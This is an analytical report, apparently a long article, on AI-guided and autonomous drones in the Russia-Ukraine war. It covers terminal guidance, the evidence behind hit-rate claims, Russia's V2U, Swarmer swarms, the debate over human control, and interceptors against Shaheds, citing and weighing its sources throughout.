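Jajcay's tally of failed flights supports the first step, and so does a Ukrainian official's account. The official told Reuters in July 2024 that the hit rate had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent for most FPV units, and to as little as 10 percent for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a November 2024 Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor, reports the figures.

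Demand for onboard guidance modules grew even though both armies had fiber-optic cable from 2024, an unjammable link that should have reduced the need for them. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company whose module takes over the last part of an attack, had delivered just over 10,000 units by November 2024. By the end of 2025 it had supplied more than 50,000, according to *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), by C.J. Chivers of The New York Times.

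Cable probably relieved the pressure at short range, but its weight and length limit its use. Russia's cheap Molniya drone uses a camera and software to finish its attack if the signal fails, and CSIS notes that this avoids the loss of range, explosive and battery life that comes with a cable. Far behind the front, a cable is no use. Trench Art describes Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps sending Hornet drones, which can finish an attack without a pilot's signal, against truck routes toward Pokrovsk that Russia had covered with jamming.

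The third step, cost, depends on only a small improvement in accuracy. A guidance module for an FPV drone costs $50 to $100, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar. Adding a $100 module to a $500 drone lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate from 20 percent to more than 24 percent.

Adoption started small. Bondar reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. By the end of 2025, NORDA and another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, had together supplied some 80,000 modules and drones, under 2 percent of the 4.5 million FPV drones Molloy gives for that year alone. Chivers found that drones under full human control were still far more abundant and caused most of the wounds. Russia may have gone further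 with some types, since CSIS says every mass-produced Molniya now has basic machine vision. In August 2026 Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 kinds of AI and machine-vision systems to strike targets, according to the Ukrainian magazine Kompyuternoe Obozrenie (2026). This count of designs doesn't show how many drones carry them.

Terminal guidance software is also useful without jamming. Hills block the signal as a drone descends, and the pilot's video can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit. The software also helps an army that is short of pilots, because soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes far longer to master.

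Jamming alone is a much weaker reason to remove the person who picks the target than to move guidance onto the drone. Bondar describes Russian portable jammers that work within roughly 200 to 300 meters. The better guidance modules can lock onto a target from 2,000 meters, so the pilot can choose it before one of these jammers cuts the link. Full autonomy becomes attractive when jamming covers the whole approach, when the target is beyond the range of any link, or when there are too few pilots.

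### What the software does

Navigation software replaces the satellite signal by matching photographs from the drone's camera to stored satellite images of the ground to work out where the drone is. Between matches, it can estimate the drone's movement from how the picture shifts. This method uses no signal that a jammer could drown out, but it needs ground with visible features. Skydio, an American manufacturer, could at first use its version only below 30 meters and later extended it to 300.

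Lock-on software takes over steering from the pilot at the end of the flight. The pilot places a marker over the target on the screen and flips a switch, and the software follows that part of the picture and steers toward it. NORDA's early modules worked from 400 meters, while the version available in summer 2025 worked from 2,000. The simplest software does not identify what it is following. The Molniya's software, for example, tracks contrast and movement and cannot distinguish an armored vehicle from a van.

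A longer lock-on range makes the drone harder to jam, but it also puts more time between the human decision and the impact. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone covers 400 meters in 14 seconds and 2,000 meters in 72. If the link fails just after lock-on at 2,000 meters, nobody can call off the attack in the remaining minute or so, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

Recognition software does part of the searching. Developers train it on pictures of tanks, trucks and people, and it marks likely targets on the pilot's screen. Bondar reports that its range rose from 300 meters to about a kilometer in combat, or two in ideal conditions. The pilot still approves the target, though the software may refine the choice. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters in November 2025 that if he put the marker near a car two or three kilometers away, the system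 would adjust to the car by itself.

In the last function, the software attacks whatever matches a type of target in a given area. X-Drone has trained drones to find an oil tank or a parked aircraft at the end of a long flight and hit it without a pilot. A person still chooses the port or airfield, and an oil tank is hard to confuse with anything else. The company's founder said it had also developed quadcopters that could attack soldiers with or without a person's approval. Pilots can cancel an attack while the link works, but DroneXL, summarizing Chivers, says it isn't clear whether any of these drones have hunted for targets on their own after losing the link.

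| Function | What a person still decides | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating by camera | The route and destination | Established on Ukrainian long-range drones |
| Locking on | The target, and whether to abort while the link works | Daily use by both armies, on a minority of drones |
| Recognizing types of target | Whether to attack what the software has marked | Common on newer designs such as the Bumblebee and Hornet |
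| Choosing a target | The area and the types of target, before launch | Likely on Russia's V2U, plus one reported Ukrainian test |

In September 2026 UNN (2026), a Ukrainian news agency, still concluded that the technology could not fully replace the operator.

### Where the 70 to 80 percent figure comes from

The most widely repeated claim about onboard guidance is that it raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It comes from Bondar's 2025 study, which drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organizations agreed with these figures. The study does not give the number of flights, the period covered or the definition of a hit, so the figures are estimates shared by informed people, including some who sold the product.

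A similar number had appeared earlier, in July 2024, when the official who spoke to Reuters predicted that AI-operated FPV drones could reach a hit rate of about 80 percent. That October, *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024), from the trade site Defense Mirror, reported that AI had already raised the hit rate from 50 to 80 percent. The maker of the Bumblebee advertised a direct-hit rate of "over 70 percent" in a sales pamphlet, and DroneXL repeated the figure in its opening summary as a fact about drones in service. The Decoder cited the CSIS range as an example of an effect that was "already measurable." None of these similar figures is a measurement that could confirm the others.

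The improvement looks larger because the baseline is low. Bondar also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs. It is 3.5 to 8 times the 10–20 percent baseline, which is more than the "three to four times" in the study's summary. The reported drop from eight or nine drones per target to one or two is roughly what these percentages imply, so it probably isn't separate evidence.

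Jamming and interference ended 37 of every 100 flights in Jajcay's tally, which gives a rough idea of how much terminal guidance could help. If guidance had saved all 37, and they had then succeeded at the same rate as the other flights, about 84 of the 100 would have reached the target and 68 would have exploded on it. But guidance can save a flight only if the pilot has already found the target and locked on. If it had saved half of the 37, about 69 would have reached the target and 56 would have exploded. The software might also prevent some ordinary misses, though it can't fix a faulty charge. On these assumptions, 70 to 80 percent is believable as the share of drones that reach a target once the pilot has locked on, but too high as the share of all flights that end in an explosion on the target.

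Later reports are less favorable. Euromaidan Press, summarizing a Forbes article, said that developers claimed 80 percent while frontline commanders reported mixed results, and that human pilots were still better. Technicians in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, which uses some of the best of these drones, told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be less accurate than those controlled by skilled humans. People in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder that the software often needed improvement and that results depended on conditions. None of these reports includes a count of launches and hits.

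Terminal guidance very likely helps where jamming is heavy, especially for average pilots. Mex said that without it, his crew could not have hit one target, apparently a tank, at 20 kilometers. But nobody has shown publicly that it quadruples the hit rate across an army.

### Partial autonomy in the Bumblebee and Hornet

The best-documented partly autonomous drones come from a venture founded by Eric Schmidt, now called Perennial Autonomy. Its Bumblebee is a quadcopter that marks possible targets for the pilot and attacks the one the pilot selects. Chivers described a 2025 strike on abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary FPV drones. The Bumblebee also lost its signal on the way down, but it kept flying and hit an outside wall. Another drone filmed the impact, but nobody could tell whether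 the strike had hurt anyone.

In April 2025 two Bumblebees attacked an armored vehicle that carried a jammer and was covered in protective screens. The vehicle stopped only after the second hit. By then Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions, according to the manufacturer's pamphlet. One Russian analyst concluded that there were no effective countermeasures, but soldiers could still shoot the drones down. Chivers reports that the early version had no night camera and could fly only by day. Filmed strikes, pilots' accounts and Russian examinations of wrecks provide strong evidence that Bumblebees finish attacks without a pilot. Chivers's Ukrainian sources said that the company's engineers had not programmed full autonomy and that a person had to designate each target.

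The same company's Hornet, a larger fixed-wing attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometers, shows how fast such weapons have spread. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reported for the defense publisher Janes that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to September 2026, or over 100 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to the same unnamed defense source who gave the total.

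It is less clear who chooses a Hornet's target. Janes describes a system able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but that description doesn't establish whether a person approves each target. A Russian security source told the state agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew preset routes, while some, aimed at valuable targets, remained under active control. Ukraine's policy and the company's practice with the Bumblebee both suggest that a person still decides, but no public evidence shows whether this holds across 10,000 flights.

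### Russia's V2U

Video is poor evidence of autonomy because software and a good pilot can produce similar flights. The maker of Russia's Lancet attack drone publicized a hit on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and Russian reports credited the Lancet with advanced automatic guidance. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told CSIS that the maneuvers looked more like direct human control. Wreckage is better evidence because a drone with no receiver can't have been flown remotely.

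The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometers and a warhead of about three kilograms. In April 2026, Bondar concluded in CSIS's report on Russian drones that it was likely the first fully autonomous system Russia had used in combat. The main evidence comes from wreckage. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile networks, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator. They carried a camera, a laser altimeter and an Nvidia computer able to run image-recognition software.

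The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could steer these later drones or call them off. It doesn't show that they chose their own targets, since a drone without a radio could also fly to fixed coordinates, as a basic Shahed does. Autonomous target selection is still likely, given the onboard computer, the software that Ukrainian analysts recovered, the drones' observed behavior, and the statement by Ukraine's military intelligence that the V2U can search for and select targets. Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war.

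A person may have chosen the target in the best-known V2U attack. In May 2025 seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the electronic warfare specialist, reported the attack, and Bondar treats it as an example of autonomous target selection. But it happened before the versions without modems appeared, and according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, the V2U of that period could also be flown by hand over a Ukrainian mobile network. Bondar says that Russia has kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties, but no public record shows that its software, rather than an operator, chose any of the people killed.

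Other researchers had described less autonomy. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify targets. In December, Chivers wrote that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. The wrecks from that autumn are newer than the institute's evidence and make Bondar's view more plausible.

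### The reported killings near Chasiv Yar

There is much less evidence that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones have killed people. In June 2026, New Scientist reported an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, of a one-time test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He said ten quadcopters flew several kilometers to an area at the front, switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever targets they found. His current company was not involved.

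There was apparently no video from the autonomous drones. According to an Ars Technica story reposted as fivenewscrypto's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), piloted drones flew over afterward and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. But that stretch of front was under constant fire, so the men might have been killed by a shell or another drone, or died before the test began. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the mid-2024 date poorly because Russia was then attacking Chasiv Yar.

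Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that it has good reason not to, because Ukraine officially fields no such systems. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry and may well know that a test took place. His account is credible evidence that Ukrainians tried such a weapon, but only weakly supports the claim that it killed anyone.

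Even if he is right about the deaths, ten drones killed only about two people. Nobody is known to have repeated the test. Tom's Hardware cites an academic who inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That is possible, but Ukraine's ban on letting software make the final choice of human targets would also explain why the test happened only once.

### How the software fails

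Bondar's 2025 study says both that AI can identify targets despite decoys and camouflage and that these confuse algorithms and people alike. Both can be true at different times, because software trained on last month's decoys may recognize them reliably until the enemy builds different ones. Developers therefore keep retraining it on new footage. Fog, rain, snow and darkness also make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective. When American soldiers tested a newer Bumblebee as an interceptor, an operator told Janes that the software was worse at picking out a drone against trees than against the sky, and some of the interceptors missed before succeeding on a later pass.

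Demonstrations tend to avoid these problems. Chivers watched a NORDA drone chase an SUV for half an hour without losing it, but the car was alone in open fields, in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way. Crews told Bondar that current systems would probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at a weak point, so a hit may not be enough to disable it.

Mistakes about people are more serious, and better cameras won't prevent them all. Both armies drive civilian cars and vans, so recognizing a van correctly doesn't reveal who is in it. The Ukrainian company ZIR includes civilian cars and minivans among the target types its software can identify. Long War Journal suggests that the V2Us at Velykyi Burluk, if they did choose their targets, may have misidentified civilian vehicles as military or been programmed to attack both.

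How many civilians such a weapon hits depends heavily on where an army releases it. Suppose the software correctly flags 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones, and the drones attack everything it flags. On a road near the front with 95 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, fewer than one attack in 300 would hit a civilian vehicle. In a village with 10 military vehicles and 90 civilian ones, a third of attacks would. The V2U can fly well into areas where people still live.

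### The dispute over human control

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, argues for a prohibition. He told Chivers that autonomous target selection is "a moral line that should not be crossed," because a program that applies rules to sensor data can't make moral judgments and shouldn't determine who dies. His objection would apply even if the software made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

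Mako's argument is more practical. The laws of war require someone to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If software makes the choice, responsibility could fall on the engineer, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. A drone with no link may also leave no video or operator's log, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny. In the Chasiv Yar account, even the people who ran the test had to guess what their drones had done.

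Ukraine wants more autonomy partly because it is short of soldiers. Bondar found that Ukrainian officials broadly agreed that the country's survival depended on replacing people at the front with machines. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, told Chivers in 2025 that Ukraine had to field AI drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. X-Drone's founder, who fought Russian troops near his home in Kyiv in 2022, called the work necessary. Some developers are still uneasy about it. "I think we created the monster," said Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA.

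Ukraine has a strong argument that it needs terminal guidance, which gets drones through jamming and leaves the choice of target to a person. The argument that it needs full autonomy is weaker, at least with present technology, because skilled people still choose and hit targets better than software does. Ukraine therefore loses fairly little for now by holding back from full autonomy. It would lose more if Russian jamming reached far enough to cut the link before pilots could see their targets, or if Russia gained a clear advantage from weapons like the V2U.

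Official policy still favors human control. Ukraine's defense ministry said in August 2026 that a person always makes the final decision to strike (InternetUA, 2026). But Tom's Hardware says officials at Kokhanovskyy's press conference described talks with arms companies about loosening the rules. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate". Years of United Nations talks have produced no binding limits, and Mako says the United States, Russia and China have tended to resist such limits.

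Jamming makes onboard guidance useful, but it also blocks the order to abort, so it is hard to promise that a person can always intervene. With lock-on, a person has to decide before the link fails. With a weapon like the V2U, the decision has to come before launch, when nobody knows exactly what the drone will find. Mako wants the Pentagon to state when commanders may and may not take people out of the decision, particularly where jamming is heavy.

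## Whether drones have fought as swarms

Drones in a swarm share information and divide the task during the attack, whereas terminal guidance works on a single drone. Small groups of Ukrainian drones have fought as swarms, and small Russian groups may have. Nobody has publicly documented a large swarm in battle.

### Salvos that people call swarms

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm strictly, as drones that exchange information, reassign tasks and adapt to losses, even under jamming. Drones that follow a synchronized plan without communicating don't qualify, even if the attack looks the same from the ground.

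Russia's Shahed raids don't qualify as swarms either. The drones generally fly assigned routes, and Militarnyi found no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. In May 2026 the Ukrainian military expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi said that Russian drones now pass information to one another in flight and change their routes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026). His claim that they exchange data is credible, since some Shaheds carry mesh modems. But if the network only relays an operator's order to change course, the operator is still coordinating them.

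Operation Spider Web was also a salvo, because the coordination took place before the attack, during 18 months of planning. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 RUSI commentary by Bob Tollast, calls the attack "swarm-like" because the drones used machine vision and autopilot software. That software helped each drone fly, and Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organization Dignitas, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that it mainly stabilized the drones and supported their operators.

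### How Ukraine's Swarmer groups fight

The best evidence of real swarming comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company whose software runs on drones from different manufacturers. Ukrainian units first used it to lay mines and later to attack Russian troops, vehicles and infrastructure, according to DroneXL (2025). In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a night attack in which three drones autonomously coordinated when to strike.

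*Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) and *Drone Swarms Go to War* both summarize the Journal's account. The crew consists of a planner, a navigator and an operator. The operator marks an area to search, one drone sends back video of it, and the operator then chooses a target and orders the attack. Two large quadcopters, each carrying up to 25 small bombs, work out which goes first and when, based on their distance from the target, their battery levels and their remaining bombs. They keep attacking until the software classifies the target as destroyed. The drones meet the definition of a swarm, though a very small one.

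The operator can call off the attack but can transmit to the group only once a minute, so the order may come too late. According to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, has even said that a person can't step in to correct a swarm as they can a single drone.

Swarmer's executives also describe human control differently. Alex Fink, who heads its American business, told AFP that people, not software, should decide what counts as a valid target. Kupriienko gave the example of ten drones sent to find and destroy tanks or jammers in a set area, where the person who assigns the task is responsible for making sure no civilians are there. Here a person approves the area and the type of target, but software picks the individual vehicle. Accounts of Swarmer's combat missions describe the arrangement Fink favors.

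An officer told the Wall Street Journal that one unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight drones together. Swarmer had tested groups of 25, was preparing a test with 100 and had designed the software for up to 690.

Larger groups have more to communicate. At one stage Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about every other member. A group of n drones contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of relationships to keep up to date rises much faster than the number of drones:

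| Group | Drones | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical combat mission | 3 | 3 |
| Largest reported in combat | 8 | 28 |
| Largest reported test | 25 | 300 |
| Test planned in 2025 | 100 | 4,950 |
| Design limit | 690 | 237,705 |

Engineers can avoid much of this growth by having each drone broadcast one message to the whole group. Traffic then grows only in proportion to the number of drones, but they all still have to share the same radio channels.

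Swarmer's own totals are much larger than the officer's. Kupriienko cited 70,000 operations to Defense One (2025), and by spring 2026 the company had reported more than 100,000 combat missions. These totals don't show how many missions involved a coordinated group. Fink told AFP that the software sometimes only brings several drones to an area, where pilots take over and carry out the attack manually. The officer's 100 missions are better evidence of swarming, although they come from one unit.

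### What Ukraine has fielded since

By spring 2026 Swarmer had spent six or seven months adapting its software to groups of ten or more FPV drones. That year Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defense ministry's AI center, said swarms were in testing, and Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said mass deployment was possible "in the coming years," according to Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*. At a conference in Lviv, the military expert Yury Fedorenko said that everyone kept asking where the swarms were.

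In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) say that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and urge NATO to follow. Fink has an obvious commercial interest, but the sources disagree mostly about scale. Some units can routinely use groups of three while groups of a hundred exist only in tests. In August 2026 Militarnyi judged that neither army had achieved coordination at scale, and in November the Ukrainian news site LB.ua still described swarming as the next step. No result of the planned test with 100 drones appears to be public.

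*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a simpler technology in use at the front, with which the Da Vinci Wolves battalion delivers cargo using groups of drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each one by hand only in the last few minutes. The ministry says the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month but gives no totals. In this account, one person handles several drones under jamming, but the drones don't appear to divide any work among themselves.

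A demonstration in Maryland by Auterion, an American drone software company, came closer to an attack. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article, five quadcopters flew in a V formation toward an old British tank. The operator used video from the lead drone to mark five spots on the tank, then pressed a button. Each drone locked on to its spot and flew the last 200 meters without help. The drones carried chalk instead of explosives, and all five hit. Because the operator had divided up the target, the test mainly demonstrated terminal guidance on five drones at once. The tank was also undefended.

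### What the V2U's wing markings show

Russia's V2U attack drone flies in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal. Serhiy Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us over Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 formed a circle before diving. He said they used colors painted on their wings to recognize each other and stay in formation.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, infers that the drones coordinate visually, but says this can't be confirmed. They may fly at different heights so that their cameras can see markings on the other drones' wings, which the software uses to tell them apart. A radio jammer would then have nothing to block. If air defenses shoot one drone down, the others reportedly take evasive action and then regroup.

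The circle is weak evidence of swarming, because seven drones programmed to wait at the same point could also form one. Crews might paint wings just to tell the drones apart. The V2Us of that period also had modems, so they might have exchanged data by radio, or a person might have directed them. Ukraine's military intelligence did not address swarming in its account of the drone.

Regrouping after a loss is harder to explain with a preset route. It would be strong evidence if the footage showed the later V2Us, which had no modem. The drones probably keep track of each other in flight. The definition also requires them to divide targets among themselves, which is much less certain.

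In 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt said its planned Grom drone would command up to ten smaller ones, which would reassign tasks and replace lost members. In 2023 it announced a partnership with another company to develop swarm software. CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had fielded such a system, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm any use of one. Bondar considers the lack of evidence significant because Russia readily tries unfinished weapons in combat.

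### Swarms in other wars

Analysts called Ukraine's use of Swarmer the first known routine use of swarming in combat, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. There may have been isolated earlier cases. New Scientist reported in 2021 that Israel had used a swarm of small drones to find and attack Hamas fighters in Gaza that May, but the public details don't show how much the drones coordinated with each other.

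Iran's drone attacks on Israel were not swarm attacks. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* notes that strategists sometimes call a mass launch of Shaheds a "rudimentary swarm", but launch crews load each drone's route before takeoff.

### What coordination adds

A planner can assign targets and arrival times before launch, and if nothing changes, the drones don't need to communicate. Coordination helps when a target moves or some drones are lost on the way.

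Suppose ten drones attack five targets. Each drone has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving the approach, and every survivor hits the target it attacks. A salvo that assigns two drones to each target hits 3.75 targets on average. In a swarm, the survivors divide the targets among themselves once the losses are known, which raises the average to about 4.4. A salvo would need 15 drones to match that, so it would be worth paying up to 50 percent more per drone for coordination.

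Coordination helps much less if most drones fail. If each drone has a 20 percent chance of survival, a salvo of 12 uncoordinated drones does slightly better than a coordinated swarm of ten, because so few drones arrive that they rarely attack the same target. If a jammer stops the whole group, there are no drones left to reassign. The FPV hit rates from Ukraine, between a fifth and a little under half, suggest that armies would often gain more by making each drone reliable before trying to coordinate them.

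Coordination can also reduce the number of people a mission needs. Kupriienko said that Swarmer's software cut the crew for a mission from nine to three. For a group of three drones, that means one person per drone instead of three. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), he said that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but fewer in practice, mainly because people have to prepare every drone. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* compares the V2U with fiber-optic drones, which resist jamming but need one operator each. Drones like the V2U might resist jamming without needing an operator each.

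### What coordination costs

The drones need a radio link or some other way of sensing each other. Links between neighbors are harder to jam than a pilot's link because they are shorter. If a drone is one kilometer from a jammer and 100 meters from another drone with an equally powerful transmitter, the jamming is a hundredth as strong as the neighbor's signal. If the two drones are a kilometer apart, the jamming and the signal are equally strong. Swarmer's drones spread out to avoid presenting a single target, and the farther they spread, the more of this advantage they lose. The drones also can't dodge when someone shoots at them.

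Swarm drones cost more, which Cherevko says may limit large orders. Euromaidan Press reports that when an attachment is expensive, pilots often buy another drone instead. Buyers are also wary after a bad experience with AI guidance. Sales of AI guidance rose sharply in March 2024 but collapsed by June, after one company sold cheap kits without training and soldiers found that the kits didn't work.

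Testing is harder for a group than for a single drone. Kupriienko says developers have to prepare for lost links, navigation errors and faulty payloads, all of which depend on the terrain and the jamming. Mistakes can also spread within a group. If one drone misidentifies a van as a military vehicle and passes the error to the others, several may attack it.

### One operator with many drones

Tollast's RUSI commentary proposes having one operator control many drones that can react only in limited ways, which is a nearer-term goal than a fully coordinated swarm. A small team with a planning app could direct tens of fixed-wing drones at distant targets. Each drone could change its route or turn back when it met jamming, without coordinating with the others. The Ukrainian cargo flights are an early version of this approach.

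As early as 2015, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones from a single ground station, and a 2016 demonstration launched 100 small Perdix drones from the air. Onboard computers and radio networks have improved greatly since then. Tollast's approach would require fewer pilots and less planning time. It would also avoid the hardest problem, getting a large group of drones to make good decisions together while the enemy is shooting at them and jamming them.

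### How much the case against expensive weapons depends on swarms

The drones that caused most of the losses in Ukraine had their own pilots or flew in salvos, so the argument that drones have already made tanks obsolete doesn't depend on swarms. Predictions about the next war often do depend on them, such as the idea that a few operators will overwhelm a fleet or an armored brigade with hundreds of cooperating drones. That would take groups tens of times larger than the eight drones reported in combat. Public accounts of Swarmer's missions also don't describe an attack on a warship or a modern air defense system. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone autonomy company The Fourth Law, told AFP that swarms were "totally overhyped" and that autonomy in individual drones mattered more. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the combat record so far supports it.

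Salvos may already achieve much of what people expect from swarms, so expensive weapons may be at risk even if drones don't fight as swarms. An air defense runs out of capacity when too many drones arrive, whether or not they communicate with each other. Militarnyi calls Russia's method effective even without coordination in flight, because Russia mixes in decoys and varies the drones' routes and altitudes. In Ukraine's Operation Spider Web, a salvo of drones hit Russian strategic bombers.

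Salvos work best against power stations, depots and parked aircraft, which stay where the planner expects them. They should do worse against moving vehicles or ships, because the plan can be out of date before the drones arrive. Tollast also cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, and he attributes this to a lack of good planning software. But an attacker can make up for some inefficiency by sending more drones. In the example with five targets, an army that can't get ten drones to coordinate can send 15, if it has enough people to launch them.

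## Long-range drones against air defense in Russia's war in Ukraine

Russia began its full-scale invasion with too few long-range missiles to do the damage it hoped to do. According to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a RUSI paper by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), Russia made roughly 150 recorded cruise missile strikes in the first month, and from April to July 2022 it usually fired only 4 to 10 missiles at each target. In late 2022 it added the Shahed, a drone cheap enough to launch night after night. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans say Russia has since mixed cheap weapons with advanced ones to wear down Ukraine's infrastructure and its stock of interceptor missiles. A Shahed that Ukraine shoots down with a scarce missile can therefore still help Russia.

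Ukraine shot down about 220 Shaheds in September and October 2022 combined, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. In October 2026 alone, Ukraine reported stopping 7,143 Shaheds and similar drones.

### Guns, jamming and decoys

A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 180 kilometers an hour, slowly enough for soldiers to shoot it down with a machine gun from the back of a pickup truck. Ukraine sent out mobile teams to do this and jammed the drones' satellite navigation. Russia varied the drones' routes and altitudes, fitted antennas that resist jamming, and sent decoys along with them so that defenders would spend time and ammunition on the decoys. One decoy, the Parodiya, imitates a Shahed on radar. Another, the Gerbera, is a lighter, cheaper drone that Russia also uses for attack.

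Counting decoys also makes Ukraine's totals look better. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 4,455 other drones stopped in October 2026. The second group combines propeller-driven Shaheds with Gerbera and Parodiya decoys. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* leaves out the decoys and reports that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 Shaheds launched, or 75 percent. By subtraction, about 2,280 of the 7,143 drones stopped, nearly a third, were decoys. If Ukraine stopped nine in ten of the decoys launched, including them would raise the month's rate from 75 to 79 percent.

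Many official counts also include jammed drones, which may miss their targets and still hit something else when they come down.

Ukraine's interception rate fell in 2025, then rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). The share of drones getting through halved, from about 20 percent to 10, so Russia would have had to launch twice as many to get the same number through. Ukraine's defense ministry credited new air defense systems and improvements to proven ones.

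### How an interceptor drone catches a Shahed

Ukraine tested interceptor drones, one of the newer air defense systems, in 2025 and began using them on a large scale in 2026. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types, according to *A war of drones*, an analysis by Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) for the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty.

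UNITED24 Media says Ukraine's Swedish-built radar aircraft can track targets 300 to 400 kilometers away. Giraffe ground radars reach up to 100 kilometers, and the smaller RADA radars reach 10 to 35. The Earth's curvature hides low-flying drones from ground radars until they are much closer, and Ukraine doesn't have enough of these radars to cover the country. Other ground sensors, including microphones that pick up engine noise, fill some of the gaps.

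A command post then passes the drone's position, height and heading to a crew near its path. The crew launches an interceptor toward a point ahead of the drone. The pilot follows directions from the radar until the target appears in the interceptor's camera. Then the pilot, or software that has locked on to the target, steers the interceptor into the drone or close enough to destroy it with an explosive charge. An interceptor that misses a propeller-driven Shahed on the first pass can turn around and try again if it is faster than the Shahed.

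The method was severely tested between May 11 and 17, when Russia launched 2,500 drones. Harasym and colleagues found that Ukraine was shooting them down at a high rate. Russian launches then fell noticeably, which the researchers interpret as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage. The timing is consistent with this, but Russia was also about to switch to a different kind of drone, so launches may have fallen partly because its factories were changing what they made.

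### Why speed defeats the interceptors

Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. The gap between drones launched and drones stopped began to widen in June. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

A rough calculation shows how much difference speed makes. Suppose a radar picks up a drone L kilometers before the point on its path that is closest to an interceptor crew. The drone flies at speed v, the crew needs time T to get its interceptor into the air, and the interceptor flies at speed u. To meet the drone at that closest point, the crew can be no farther from it than

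u × (L/v − T)

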